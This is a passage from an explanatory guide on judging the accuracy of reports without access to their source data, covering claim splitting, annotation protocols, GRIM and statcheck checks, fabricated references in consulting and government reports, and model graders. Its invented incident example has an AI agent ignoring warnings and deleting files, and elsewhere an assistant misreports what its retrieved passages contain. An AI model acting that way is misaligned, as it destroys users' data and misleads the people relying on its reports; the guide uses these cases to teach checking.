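Before the rating starts, a second person should compare the list of claims with the report. This check requires no source data. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reviewed 120 automatic splits and found problems in 11. Five of the 11 splits slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the splits hardly affected the average score, but a slight change of meaning could still matter in a claim like the third one.

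### How small the claims should be

Min and colleagues introduced the best-known scoring method based on small units. They call the unit an atomic fact, meaning a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. In the ChatGPT biographies they studied, a sentence contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A text's FActScore is

*supported facts* / *all facts*.

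The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption fits an incident report badly. If Log B is the real log, claim 3 is false and claim 6 has no support, so the paragraph scores 6 out of 8 (75%). The false claim about the retries lowers the score no more than a wrong completion time would, although it matters far more. Leaving out the muted alert doesn't affect the score, because the method counts only what the text contains.

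The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Splitting claim 1 into "a migration took place", "it failed" and "the failure came at 02:14" would change the paragraph's score to 8 out of 10, or 80%, even though the text is the same. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end, since "California has implemented a plastic bag ban" can be reduced as far as "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. All graders should therefore work from the same list of claims, and a separate label for importance can show which errors matter most.

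Later methods put back some of the context that small units lose. According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), SAFE replaces pronouns with names, Molecular Facts and DnDScore add enough to identify the person or thing in question, and VeriScore keeps details of time and place. But a single wrong detail can then make the whole claim count as false. In the paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", this would happen if the year was wrong, even if the figure was right. The paper's method, also called TriQua, checks such a claim as a whole but scores the core statement and each detail separately.

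The size of the unit makes little difference to an overall score. The researchers compared TriQua, VeriScore and a third method on 157 ChatGPT biographies, using five models as checkers. Scores from all three methods correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.91, and TriQua's average error was usually lower by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit size matters more to someone who has to act on a particular claim and needs to know which part is wrong.

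Splitting short claims further doesn't reliably improve verdicts either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), breaking each claim into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports gains on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but no real gain when the parts shared the evidence for the whole claim. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse because some questions led the model away from the main point. These tests used models that had evidence and were checking short claims, so they don't justify rating a long report as a whole, but they do suggest leaving a sentence intact if a grader can check it in one step.

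### Uncheckable claims and "cannot tell"

Marking a claim as uncheckable is a judgement about the material, made before the rating starts. "Cannot tell" is a grader's verdict after trying to check the claim. Recording both lets you compare them. If graders rarely answer "cannot tell" on claims marked uncheckable, they are probably guessing. If they often do so on claims marked checkable, they may be rushing, or the marking may be wrong.

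Claims that seem uncheckable should stay on the list, because graders sometimes find a way to settle them. Thomson and colleagues told annotators of basketball summaries to look back no more than five games. Some still refuted claims about longer periods, since a team that has lost its last five games can't have won four of its last eight.

Graders may also be unable to judge a sentence's accuracy because its wording is unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson's splitting tool labels a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means. Unclear wording deserves its own label on the rating form, because more data wouldn't help graders who don't know what a sentence claims.

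The share of "cannot tell" answers belongs next to the accuracy figure. Suppose that graders with access to public records confirm 30 of the incident report's 400 claims, refute 2 and can't settle the other 368. Of the settled claims, 94% are accurate. But even if all 32 verdicts are right, the whole report's accuracy could be anywhere from 7.5%, if every unsettled claim is false, to 99.5%, if every one is true. Readers who saw only the 94% wouldn't know that the graders had settled just 8% of the claims.

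### How Thomson and colleagues marked errors

Graders in the basketball study highlighted errors directly in a summary of about 300 words instead of working through a list of claims. They chose a category for each error and gave a correction or an explanation. The table shows the six categories, with examples mostly from a machine-written account of a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns.

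| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | "Monday" for a game played on Wednesday |
| Number | 59 first-half points for the Grizzlies, who scored 46 |
| Word | A "strong" first half for the Grizzlies, who were behind |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", in a passage about the Grizzlies, when he played for the Suns |
| Not checkable | A player's scoring average for the season so far |
| Other | Nonsensical phrases |

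The context category covers statements that are literally true but lead the reader to a false conclusion. Graders who work from a list of separate claims can easily miss these, because a claim like "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points" is correct on its own. They should also read the original paragraph and mark anything misleading.

Annotators had to pass a test on a text the researchers had already marked. They then received about four pages of instructions and links to a website with the statistics for each game. Three people checked each text, and a curator kept the errors that at least two of them had found. Four people, three of whom had made the original marks, later reviewed the disputed ones. Between 92% and 98% of each annotator's marks held up after this review.

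The shares of known errors given earlier for each annotator may be too high, because the list of known errors came from the same annotators' work. As a more independent test, the researchers planted 355 errors in 40 summaries written by human reporters, and at least two of the three annotators found 94% of them. The planted errors were simple, such as a changed number or a swapped name. The annotators also found 63 mistakes that the reporters had made, which surprised the researchers.

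Even with this protocol, people can count errors differently. If a summary credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, one annotator may mark one wrong name while another marks two wrong numbers. The instructions were to choose the fewest corrections, but annotators had trouble finding the smallest set in badly garbled sentences. With a fixed list of claims, annotators avoid part of this problem and also record how many claims were right.

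*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results from a similar method. Crowdworkers with access to the source data marked errors in model-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. When the researchers reviewed 108 of the marks, they judged only 49 fully correct. Another 17 had the wrong category, and 31 were simply incorrect.

These workers had also passed a qualification test, but they spent much less time on the task. Thomson and colleagues paid about $30 per text for three annotators, at a target of $20 an hour, which implies roughly half an hour each. Kasner and colleagues' workers took just over two minutes for texts that averaged 118 words, which is about five times as fast per word. The subjects and instructions differed too, so time may not explain the whole gap. Still, graders who get two minutes a page probably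 won't produce reliable verdicts, even when they have the data.

### Separate graders for accuracy and writing

Separate scales don't fully prevent the halo effect, so it's safer to have different people rate accuracy and writing. One group can read the full report and rate its clarity and organisation. The other can judge the accuracy of each claim on the list without seeing the report's headings or layout.

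Each verdict should come with a short reason, such as "log, 02:15 to 02:19" or "seems plausible", so that a reviewer can separate verdicts based on evidence from those based on an impression. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) describes a protocol in which annotators were asked to explain every error they marked and rate its severity. Reasons may not improve the verdicts, however. When Kasner and colleagues stopped asking language models to explain their marks, the quality of the marks hardly changed.

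Confidence ratings help show which verdicts need rechecking. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 overall and 0.86 for labels given with high confidence. It was only 0.44 in the first practice round, which is a good reason to let graders practice first. But graders can agree confidently and still be wrong, especially if they all found the same polished sentence persuasive.

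### Rewriting claims in flat prose

Splitting a report into a list of claims removes its layout and some of its tone. The person preparing the list can also rewrite every claim in the same plain style, so that raters don't favor claims that sound confident over ones that sound hesitant.

The rewrite could change what the claim means. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives rewriting rules designed to hide whether a person or a model wrote a peer review. They ban the first person, emphatic adjectives and modal hedges such as "may" and "might", and the stricter version also requires each sentence to be 12 to 18 words long. For accuracy ratings, banning hedges would be a mistake, because it would make hedged claims stronger. The stricter version also turns recommendations into statements of fact, so a reviewer's advice to add an experiment becomes a claim that the experiment is absent from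 the paper.

A rewrite used for accuracy ratings should keep every hedge, number and condition in the original. A second person can then check each rewrite against its original to see whether one could be true while the other is false.

Careful rewriting can preserve the facts, at least on average. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people compared answers with versions reworded to change their length or emotional tone. On a scale where 3 means equivalent, the average ratings for factual consistency were 3.01 and 3.02. A few rewrites could still have made the facts worse, offset in the average by a few that made them better.

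It is much less clear whether flat prose makes verdicts more accurate. The closest test is in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies models that grade students' mathematics. It took 72 solutions that a model had graded badly, by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The model still graded 88.9% of them badly. Because the test used only the model's worst failures, some improvement was likely even if the rewriting had no effect. Style was therefore probably not the main problem in those cases, though this is weak evidence about people grading a report without its data. No published test seems to compare human graders' verdicts on a report before and after a neutral rewrite.

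The evidence for removing formatting is stronger, particularly when the graders are models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 pairs, four of five models preferred the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. Removing formatting is also unlikely to change the meaning.

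An organisation can test how style affects its own graders. The graders first rate a plain statement of the claim, then read the original passage and may change their verdict. The form records both answers. If the original wording makes graders more favourable without adding evidence or context, the style is probably influencing them.

### A perfect accuracy score

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes risk reports for US Department of Energy sites. The paper's evaluation of the system shows what can go wrong without these steps. A planner submits a work plan for a hazardous job. The system searches 65,107 safety and incident documents for similar events, and language models, including GPT-4o, use the results to write a report on the hazards and how to control them. The report's source data includes the work plan, the incident records and the safety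 policies.

Das and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 20 of the reports with their work plans and rate each report from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The averages were 5.0 for accuracy, 4.0 for clarity and usefulness, and 3.0 for completeness and specificity. GPT-4 wrote that the reports "consistently base hazard identifications on documented events and established safety protocols". The researchers say the accuracy score confirms that "retrieval grounding effectively prevents unsupported claims".

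The score can't support that conclusion if GPT-4 had only the work plan for comparison, and the researchers mention no other material. A work plan describes a job that hasn't happened yet, so GPT-4 could use it to check whether a report describes the job correctly, but not whether a past incident happened as described. If a report described a similar job in 2009 that ended in a flash fire, GPT-4 would need the incident record to check this. Without it, the right answer would be "cannot tell", but the researchers mention no such option on their scale, which ran from "Poor" to "Excellent". GPT-4's comment about "documented events" may just mean that the reports cited events convincingly.

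The ratings also barely distinguish one report from another. If 20 whole-number ratings average 5.0 after rounding, at most one of them was below 5. All five averages are whole numbers, as would happen if GPT-4 gave nearly every report the same marks. GPT-4 also rated all five qualities, so a good impression of the writing could have raised the accuracy score.

Another test in the same paper did compare the system's output with known answers. The researchers wrote 100 questions and reference answers from 15 incident documents, partly with AI help, and used them to choose a search component. The best option scored 75.3% for correctness. Writing short answers is a different task from writing full reports, so this figure isn't the reports' error rate, but it makes a perfect accuracy score harder to believe.

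Das and colleagues could have tested their conclusion using the incident records their system retrieves for every report. A grader could have checked each claim about a past event against these records and counted the unsupported claims. In their abstract, they list a quantitative evaluation of accuracy as future work.

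## Checking the text, its numbers and its references

Even with a good rating procedure, a grader without the source data can compare a report only with itself and with public sources. These comparisons can still find some errors. The checks range from a minute's work with a calculator to finding and reading each cited source. Several of the methods come from people who look for errors in scientific papers, usually without the data.

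### Sums, shares, dates and meanings

Here is another passage from the invented incident report, this time with deliberate mistakes:

> The agent ran 44 commands that night: 25 read files, 12 changed files and 5 deleted files. It ignored 29% of the 12 warnings it received. An engineer discovered the deletion at 09:40 and began restoring the files at 09:10. The company's backups covered 18 days, and the agent deleted about a third of them. Restoring the lost 18 days took an hour. The agent can therefore run future migrations unattended.

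| Check | Problem in the passage |
|---|---|
| Totals | The three kinds of command add up to 42, not 44 |
| Denominators | 3 of 12 warnings is 25% and 4 of 12 is 33%, so 29% is impossible |
| Order of dates | The repair starts half an hour before the discovery |
| One figure, two meanings | 18 days is the span of all the backups, then of the lost third |
| Strength of the conclusion | One night can't show that later migrations will be safe |

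A grader can find all five problems without the log, but she can't tell whether the agent ran 42 commands or 44, including two of some other kind.

Recalculating a total takes seconds. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, an article about false references, mentions a study that found at least one suspect reference in 2.6% of papers from 2025. The writer applies this rate to about seven million publications and gets "more than 110,000" affected papers, but 2.6% of seven million is 182,000. The claim is literally true, but one of the three numbers probably came from a different calculation.

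Percentages are easy to check when the reader knows what they are percentages of. In late 2025 the consulting firm EY Canada published a report on fraud in loyalty schemes, which it later withdrew over false references. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* says 16 of the 27 references were faulty, while Information Age says more than 70% of them were. Sixteen of 27 is 59%, and more than 70% would be at least 19. Both outlets were describing the same investigation by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, so one of them made a mistake or used a broader definition of a fault.

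Dates can rule out a claim. In an October 2025 report on how companies use AI agents, another consulting firm, KPMG, wrote that the East Japan Railway Company was using agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, and apparently cited a press release from 2019. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out that this was about five years before companies could buy such agents. A reader could have noticed the problem from the year in the endnote, without opening the press release.

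A figure used with two meanings is harder to notice, because the two uses may be several pages apart. An earlier article in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series found a clear case in the EY report. On page 4, EY's consultants valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and wrote that 30% to 50% of points go unused. On page 10, they gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If the second figure were right and at most half of all points go unused, all points together would be worth at least $400 billion. The consultants also wrote on one page that fraud attacks had risen 89% since 2019, and on another that the rise had taken place between 2018 and 2019.

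Journalists also sometimes change what a figure refers to within a text. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* first gives 4,000 as the number of papers with invented references, then as the number of invented references, and later puts the number of papers at nearly 3,000. So this kind of inconsistency is a sign of carelessness, but not a sign that an AI wrote the text.

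Comparing a conclusion with its evidence takes longest, because the grader has to read both closely. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) review a year of cyberattacks for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They report that phishing (messages that trick people into giving attackers access) led to malicious code in 23% of cases, and suggest that attackers might mainly use phishing for other purposes. But they also classify about 73% of phishing cases as unknown, because what happened next was unclear or varied, and the other 27% as intrusions. If the 23% is a share of all phishing cases, and the malicious code was mostly in the known intrusions, then most of those intrusions involved it, which would be evidence against the suggestion. If the 23% is a share of the known intrusions only, the suggestion fits those intrusions, but there is no evidence for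 it in the other 73% of cases.

### The GRIM test

Psychologists often publish averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) presents a way to tell whether such an average is possible. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

The sum of whole numbers is a whole number, so the mean of *n* whole-number answers must be a whole number divided by *n*. To test a reported mean, the reader multiplies it by *n*, takes the whole numbers on either side of the product, and divides each by *n*. If neither result rounds to the reported mean, that mean is impossible. Suppose a report gives a mean of 3.47 for 20 answers. Multiplying 3.47 by 20 gives 69.4, which lies between 69 and 70. Dividing those by 20 gives 3.45 and 3.50, so 20 whole-number answers cannot have a mean of 3.47.

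The test becomes weaker as the number of answers grows. There are 100 numbers with two decimal places from 3.00 to 3.99, and the mean of 20 answers can equal only 20 of them, so a wrong mean picked at random would fail 80% of the time. With *n* answers and *d* decimal places, the chance of failing is 1 − *n*/10^*d*, or zero once *n* reaches 10^*d*.

| Answers averaged | Random wrong means caught, two decimals | Random wrong means caught, one decimal |
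|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 or more | 0% | 0% |

If each person answers several questions and the researchers average all the answers, *n* is the number of people times the number of questions. Twenty people answering five questions each already make *n* too large for the test. The test would also have been useless for the risk reports that Das and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, because they gave their averages to one decimal place, and any such average is possible with 20 reports.

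Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained numbers the test could check. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received it for nine, and found at least one reporting error in each. Three of the nine needed extensive corrections. The test therefore seems to find real errors when it applies, although authors who share their data may not be typical.

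A failed test doesn't prove that the mean is wrong. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the true mean could be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47, and the mistake would be in the reported number of answers. Half-point answers and weighted averages can also make a correct mean fail the test, because the sum need not be a whole number.

The same reasoning can sometimes recover a denominator that a report leaves out. Boutemeur and colleagues give the shares of four threat categories as 42.4%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 10.6%, with no total. These percentages match 28, 18, 12 and 7 cases out of 66, with one case left over, and no total below 66 produces all four. Larger totals can produce them too, so this doesn't prove that the total was 66. But a reader who applied the 42.4% to their full dataset of 4,875 incidents would get about 2,000 attacks on mobile devices, which could be more than 70 times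 the actual number.

### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

Statcheck is a free program that runs a similar check on the results of statistical tests. A researcher who compares two groups usually reports a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reader can recompute it.

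Suppose a report gives the result "*t*(28) = 1.80, *p* = .04". The usual two-tailed p-value for that test statistic and degrees of freedom is .08. Statcheck would mark the result as inconsistent, and as grossly inconsistent because the error changes whether the result counts as significant.

The program's developers ran it on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers that used such tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency that might have affected its conclusion. *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, an earlier study of 281 articles, found that about 18% of results were wrong and that errors were more common in low-impact journals.

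These figures measure how often researchers make mistakes, not how often statcheck does. The program can raise a false alarm when a researcher uses a different but legitimate test. In the example, .04 would be correct for a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researcher predicted. Statcheck can also raise a false alarm when a researcher has corrected the p-value for running many tests. The program can read only results in a standard format, which it found in just over half of the articles from those journals. It can't detect an invented result if all three numbers agree with one another.

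Reports on logs rarely contain p-values, but they often contain other numbers that a grader can recompute from one another, such as a start time, an end time and a duration. A grader can also check which way the errors go. Nuijten (2016), in *Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals*, writes that reporting errors in psychology systematically favour significant results. Random slips in an incident report should make the agent look worse about as often as better, so a grader has reason to worry if all the errors make it look better.

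### Does the source exist?

References let the grader check a report against outside sources. She looks for the source, checks whether it makes the claim, and then looks for a reason to believe the claim. Each step takes longer than the one before, and many people stop after finding the source.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment in April 2026. The news outlet News24 then checked its bibliography and found that at least six of the 67 academic references did not exist. The Next Web reported that these references named real journals, and that editors at three of the journals confirmed they had never published the articles. Checking only the journal names would therefore not have exposed the fake references.

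Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, withdrew the draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026), from the government's news agency, quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He thought the most plausible explanation was that drafters had included AI-generated references without verifying them. He later told a parliamentary committee that internal checks had missed the problem (Zawya, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*). The department suspended two officials and appointed a seven-member panel to review the draft. At that point it aimed to publish a new version in January 2027, but *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that by September the minister was promising one by March.

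Links are even quicker to check than bibliographies, but a broken link is weaker evidence than a missing article. heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* says that researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two ENISA reports when links to the sources didn't work. The magazine Der Spiegel counted 26 wrong footnotes out of 492 in one of the reports, or about 5%. Links also break when a website changes its structure, so the researchers looked at the addresses themselves. One supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", a name Microsoft was unlikely to have used because it calls that Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard.

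ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and said staff had been allowed to use AI for minor editing. One of the two reports is almost certainly *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, which came out in the right month and has "References edited" in its change log for both December 2025 and January 2026.

GPTZero was less careful about broken links in its article on EY. It labelled one reference as hallucinated because the address returned an error, though it conceded that the publisher might have removed the page. In its later article on KPMG, it excluded dead links from its definition because people produce them too.

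### Does the source support the claim?

A real source may not contain what a writer attributes to it. Deloitte, another large consulting firm, wrote a 237-page, $290,000 report for the Australian government in 2025. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). To catch a false quotation like this, a grader has to read the judgment as well as confirm that it exists. Deloitte admitted in a revised version that it had used generative AI. Fortune also reported similar problems in a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

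The KPMG report shows that the existence of a source can be poor evidence that it supports a claim. GPTZero found that only five of the 45 references accurately cited real sources. Another 28 seemed to match a real source but had a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero also judged whether each source it could identify supported KPMG's claim. The table combines both sets of judgements.

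| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | References | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to identify | 12 | – | – | – |

Only one of the five references that passed the existence check fully supported its claim. Of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations, six matched a real source that fully supported the claim. These are small samples, but nothing here suggests that a grader could have relied on the existence check instead of reading the sources.

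In one case study, KPMG described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents to analyse weather forecasts, smart appliances and electric vehicles. The nearest matching source, a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish startup, mentioned none of these things. A grader who saw Verbund's name in the press release's headline might well have accepted the claim.

Some of GPTZero's labels are debatable. It marked one source as not supporting a claim because the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs too late, although a misplaced footnote doesn't make the claim false. It gave another source only partial credit because a human researcher would probably not have chosen such a poor one. But three of the five references it called accurate had a wrong author or year.

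GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding false references, and both articles end by inviting readers to try its Hallucination Check tool. The company says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references but has a higher rate of false positives, because it flags anything it can't find online. Fortune (2026) notes that people have often criticised AI detectors for false positives, and reports the company's reply that checking whether a paper exists is a different kind of problem. That reply is reasonable for missing papers, but it doesn't cover GPTZero's statements that passages in the two reports were probably AI-generated, which depend on the older kind of detector.

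Other evidence supports the main findings about KPMG. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and the Swiss bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG removed the report, and a spokesperson quoted by Going Concern said the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources.

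### Is the source right?

A source can exist and support the claim but still be wrong. EY's consultants cited a McKinsey report for the $200 billion in unused points, but GPTZero found that no such report exists. GPTZero also found a blog post on a small financial technology site, published six months before EY's report, that made nearly the same claim and cited the same non-existent report. A grader who found the post would have had a real page that supported the figure. She would have had to look for the post's own source to learn that no one could find a basis for the figure.

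Two sources that agree may also have copied from the same place. EY's consultants wrote that 72% of loyalty schemes had reported theft or fraud, and attributed the figure to a payment company on one page and to a fraud-prevention company on another. Both companies did publish the figure, but it seems to come from a single 2017 survey, which was already eight years old. A grader who counted the two companies as independent confirmations would have been too confident in the figure.

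Searching for confirmation of a claim can lead back to the report itself. GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated claims from EY's report when asked about loyalty fraud, and that a newspaper article mentioning the report had appeared in more than 60 Australian papers. Models that check claims by searching the web have the same problem. EY Canada later removed the report and was reviewing why it had published it, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*.

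### Invented references in medical papers

These cases became news because someone happened to check the references, so they can't show how common invented references are. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter in The Lancet, reports a much more systematic search of 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, with about 125.6 million references. The researchers' software checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and used AI to separate invented references from real ones with informal or shortened titles.

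The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to ThePrint, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880. But the rate has been rising quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

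The true rate may well be higher. The software skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented article may be less likely to have one. Practical Neurology adds that the researchers estimated how often their flags were right but not how many invented references they missed. They also couldn't determine the causes from the audit alone. These might include careless use of AI, deliberate fraud and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), although the rise since 2023 fits the spread of language models.

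Topaz told ThePrint that publishers had not yet corrected 98.4% of the papers his team flagged, so graders can't assume that a reference is sound just because it has been in print for a year or two.

### What one failure implies about the rest

A false reference leaves a claim without support, but the claim may still be true. The reference casts doubt on other claims only to the extent that the same process produced them. Topaz started his audit after an AI app inserted an invented reference while he was using it to polish one of his own papers. Several rounds of peer review missed the reference before an editor noticed it. He had written the paper himself, so the false reference was a poor guide to the quality of the research. Many cases in the audit seem to be like this, since the flagged papers had an average of 1.4 invented references each, while the average paper had about 39 references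 that the software could check.

The errors were far more widespread at KPMG, where 40 of the 45 references had problems and 14 of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify didn't support the claim at all. When failures are this common, it makes sense to distrust the whole report until someone has checked it again. A single failure matters less, particularly in a long report. Half of the psychology papers in the statcheck study had at least one inconsistent p-value, and most of those papers were presumably not worthless. A grader should therefore record how many checks she made as well as how many failed.

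It also matters which part of the report contains the error. A model writing an incident report may take its figures from the log and its references to software manuals from memory. An invented manual shows that nobody checked the references, but it's only weak evidence that the model misread the log. If the number of commands is impossible, the model probably made a mistake in its work on the log, which the grader most needs to trust, so she should doubt the other counts too.

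In South Africa, Malatsi told the committee that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge. That is a reasonable argument against discarding every proposal, since a policy can be sensible even when its bibliography is bad, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that anyone checked the content. Nobody has publicly confirmed the other 61 references either, so at least six references are invented and there may be more.

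### When every check passes

Passing every check is usually weaker evidence about a report's accuracy than failing one. Suppose half of all reports come from a careful process in which 2% of claims are false, and half from a careless process in which 30% are false. A grader who knows nothing else about a report should expect 16% of its claims to be false. Suppose also that 10% of careful reports fail at least one check. The table shows the share of false claims she should expect after the checks, depending on how often careless reports fail.

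| | Careless reports fail 60% of the time | Careless reports fail 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of false claims after a failure | 26% | 19% |
| Expected share of false claims after a clean result | 11% | 16% |

A clean result is mildly reassuring in the first column but provides almost no reassurance in the second, where careless reports pass nearly as often as careful ones. The second column is probably closer to the truth when the author model can use a calculator and a search engine, because such a model can make its totals add up and its links work while still misreading the log.

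In the ENISA report, the numbers pass a check but other parts fail. Boutemeur and colleagues attribute about 60% of intrusions to phishing, 21.3% to software vulnerabilities, 9.9% to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), 8% to malicious applications and 0.8% to insiders, which adds up to exactly 100%. A grader who checked only the sum would have had no warning about the footnotes.

Organisations can also correct the failures without examining the claims. ENISA's change log lists only edits to the references, and every link in the corrected version may work even if nobody compared the text with the new sources. Similarly, if a company runs these checks before publication and tells the model to fix whatever fails, this removes the visible signs of carelessness but leaves the errors that graders can't see.

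An invented account also passes these checks if it is consistent. The paragraph about the three retries has no wrong sums, impossible dates or false references, so it would pass with either log. A report on private data may have no public references, only pointers to lines in the log. A grader who can't open the log should record these pointers as unchecked rather than passed.

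## Using models to check the report

A model can read a report of 400 claims in seconds, but that speed doesn't solve the two-log problem. A model given only the incident report has no more information about the three retries than a person reading the same report.

Three of the four methods below give a grader who can't read the source data some additional evidence by using models that can. These models write the report again, answer questions about it or argue over it.

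| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the text alone | The report and a scoring instruction | A score, or a verdict on each claim | False claims that sound plausible |
| Comparing repeated reports | Several reports written from the same data | Claims on which the reports disagree | Errors that all the reports share |
| Questioning the author model | A claim and a request for evidence | An explanation, a quotation or a retraction | Errors that the model supports with more errors |
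| Debate | A disputed claim and two models that can read the data | Opposing arguments and a judge's verdict | Errors for which neither side shows the decisive evidence |

### Grading the text alone

In the simplest method, the organisation gives a model the report and an instruction such as "list the false claims" or "rate the accuracy from 1 to 5". The model answers from the text and what it learned in training.

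Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much accuracy a grader loses without the source. Three models judged 1,100 claims, half of them supported by a source document, once with the document and once without it. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive model hardly helped when the document was missing. All three scored within 0.022 of one another, although Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

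On news summaries, the grader's main problem was false alarms. Without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, so the 93% alone would give a misleadingly good impression of its accuracy. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences.

Other errors look like good behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. But one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The grader did not flag the answer in three runs without the passages, but did once it had them.

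A model's training can also bias its grading. When Kumar and colleagues showed a model short answers without any source, it flagged 20% of the correct ones. When they added the question, it flagged 54%. They suspect that the question led the model to generate its own answer and compare the given one against it, though the wording of the instructions also differed. Supplying an answer key doesn't always prevent this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that contradicted what models had learned in training, and the models often failed to follow them. Incident reports describe many unusual events, so a model that grades by what it learned in training may reject a true claim because it is surprising.

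### A test with planted errors

The test closest to the incident report comes from medicine. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took records of AI agents doing tasks in a simulated hospital system, such as looking up a laboratory result and ordering a drug. She copied 193 correct runs to make 416 faulty ones, each with one planted error. Some had the wrong patient or ten times the right dose, and others skipped a required laboratory check. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

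Her main measure subtracts the share of correct runs a model flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. A model that flags every run or no runs scores 0. The graders that were given only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0, because they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. They scored no better on errors that had changed the final answer, because they had no record to compare it with.

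With the agent's full record, the models' average score rose to 0.75, but they still scored only 0.45 on misreported values, where the agent stated a figure that contradicted the hospital data. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that had passed a run as safe, the model mentioned the contradiction in its explanation but passed the run anyway. Ghafouri calculates that at an error rate of 1%, only a quarter of even the best model's warnings would be right.

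Models also differ in how readily they flag errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had people and models mark errors in 496 short hotel descriptions, with the source text available. Two groups of people each found no errors in about 58% of the descriptions. GPT-4o found no errors in about 4%, and o3-mini in about 99%. The human marks were also unreliable, but an organisation that switched from one model to the other would have reached the opposite conclusion about the same descriptions.

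### Length, style and family

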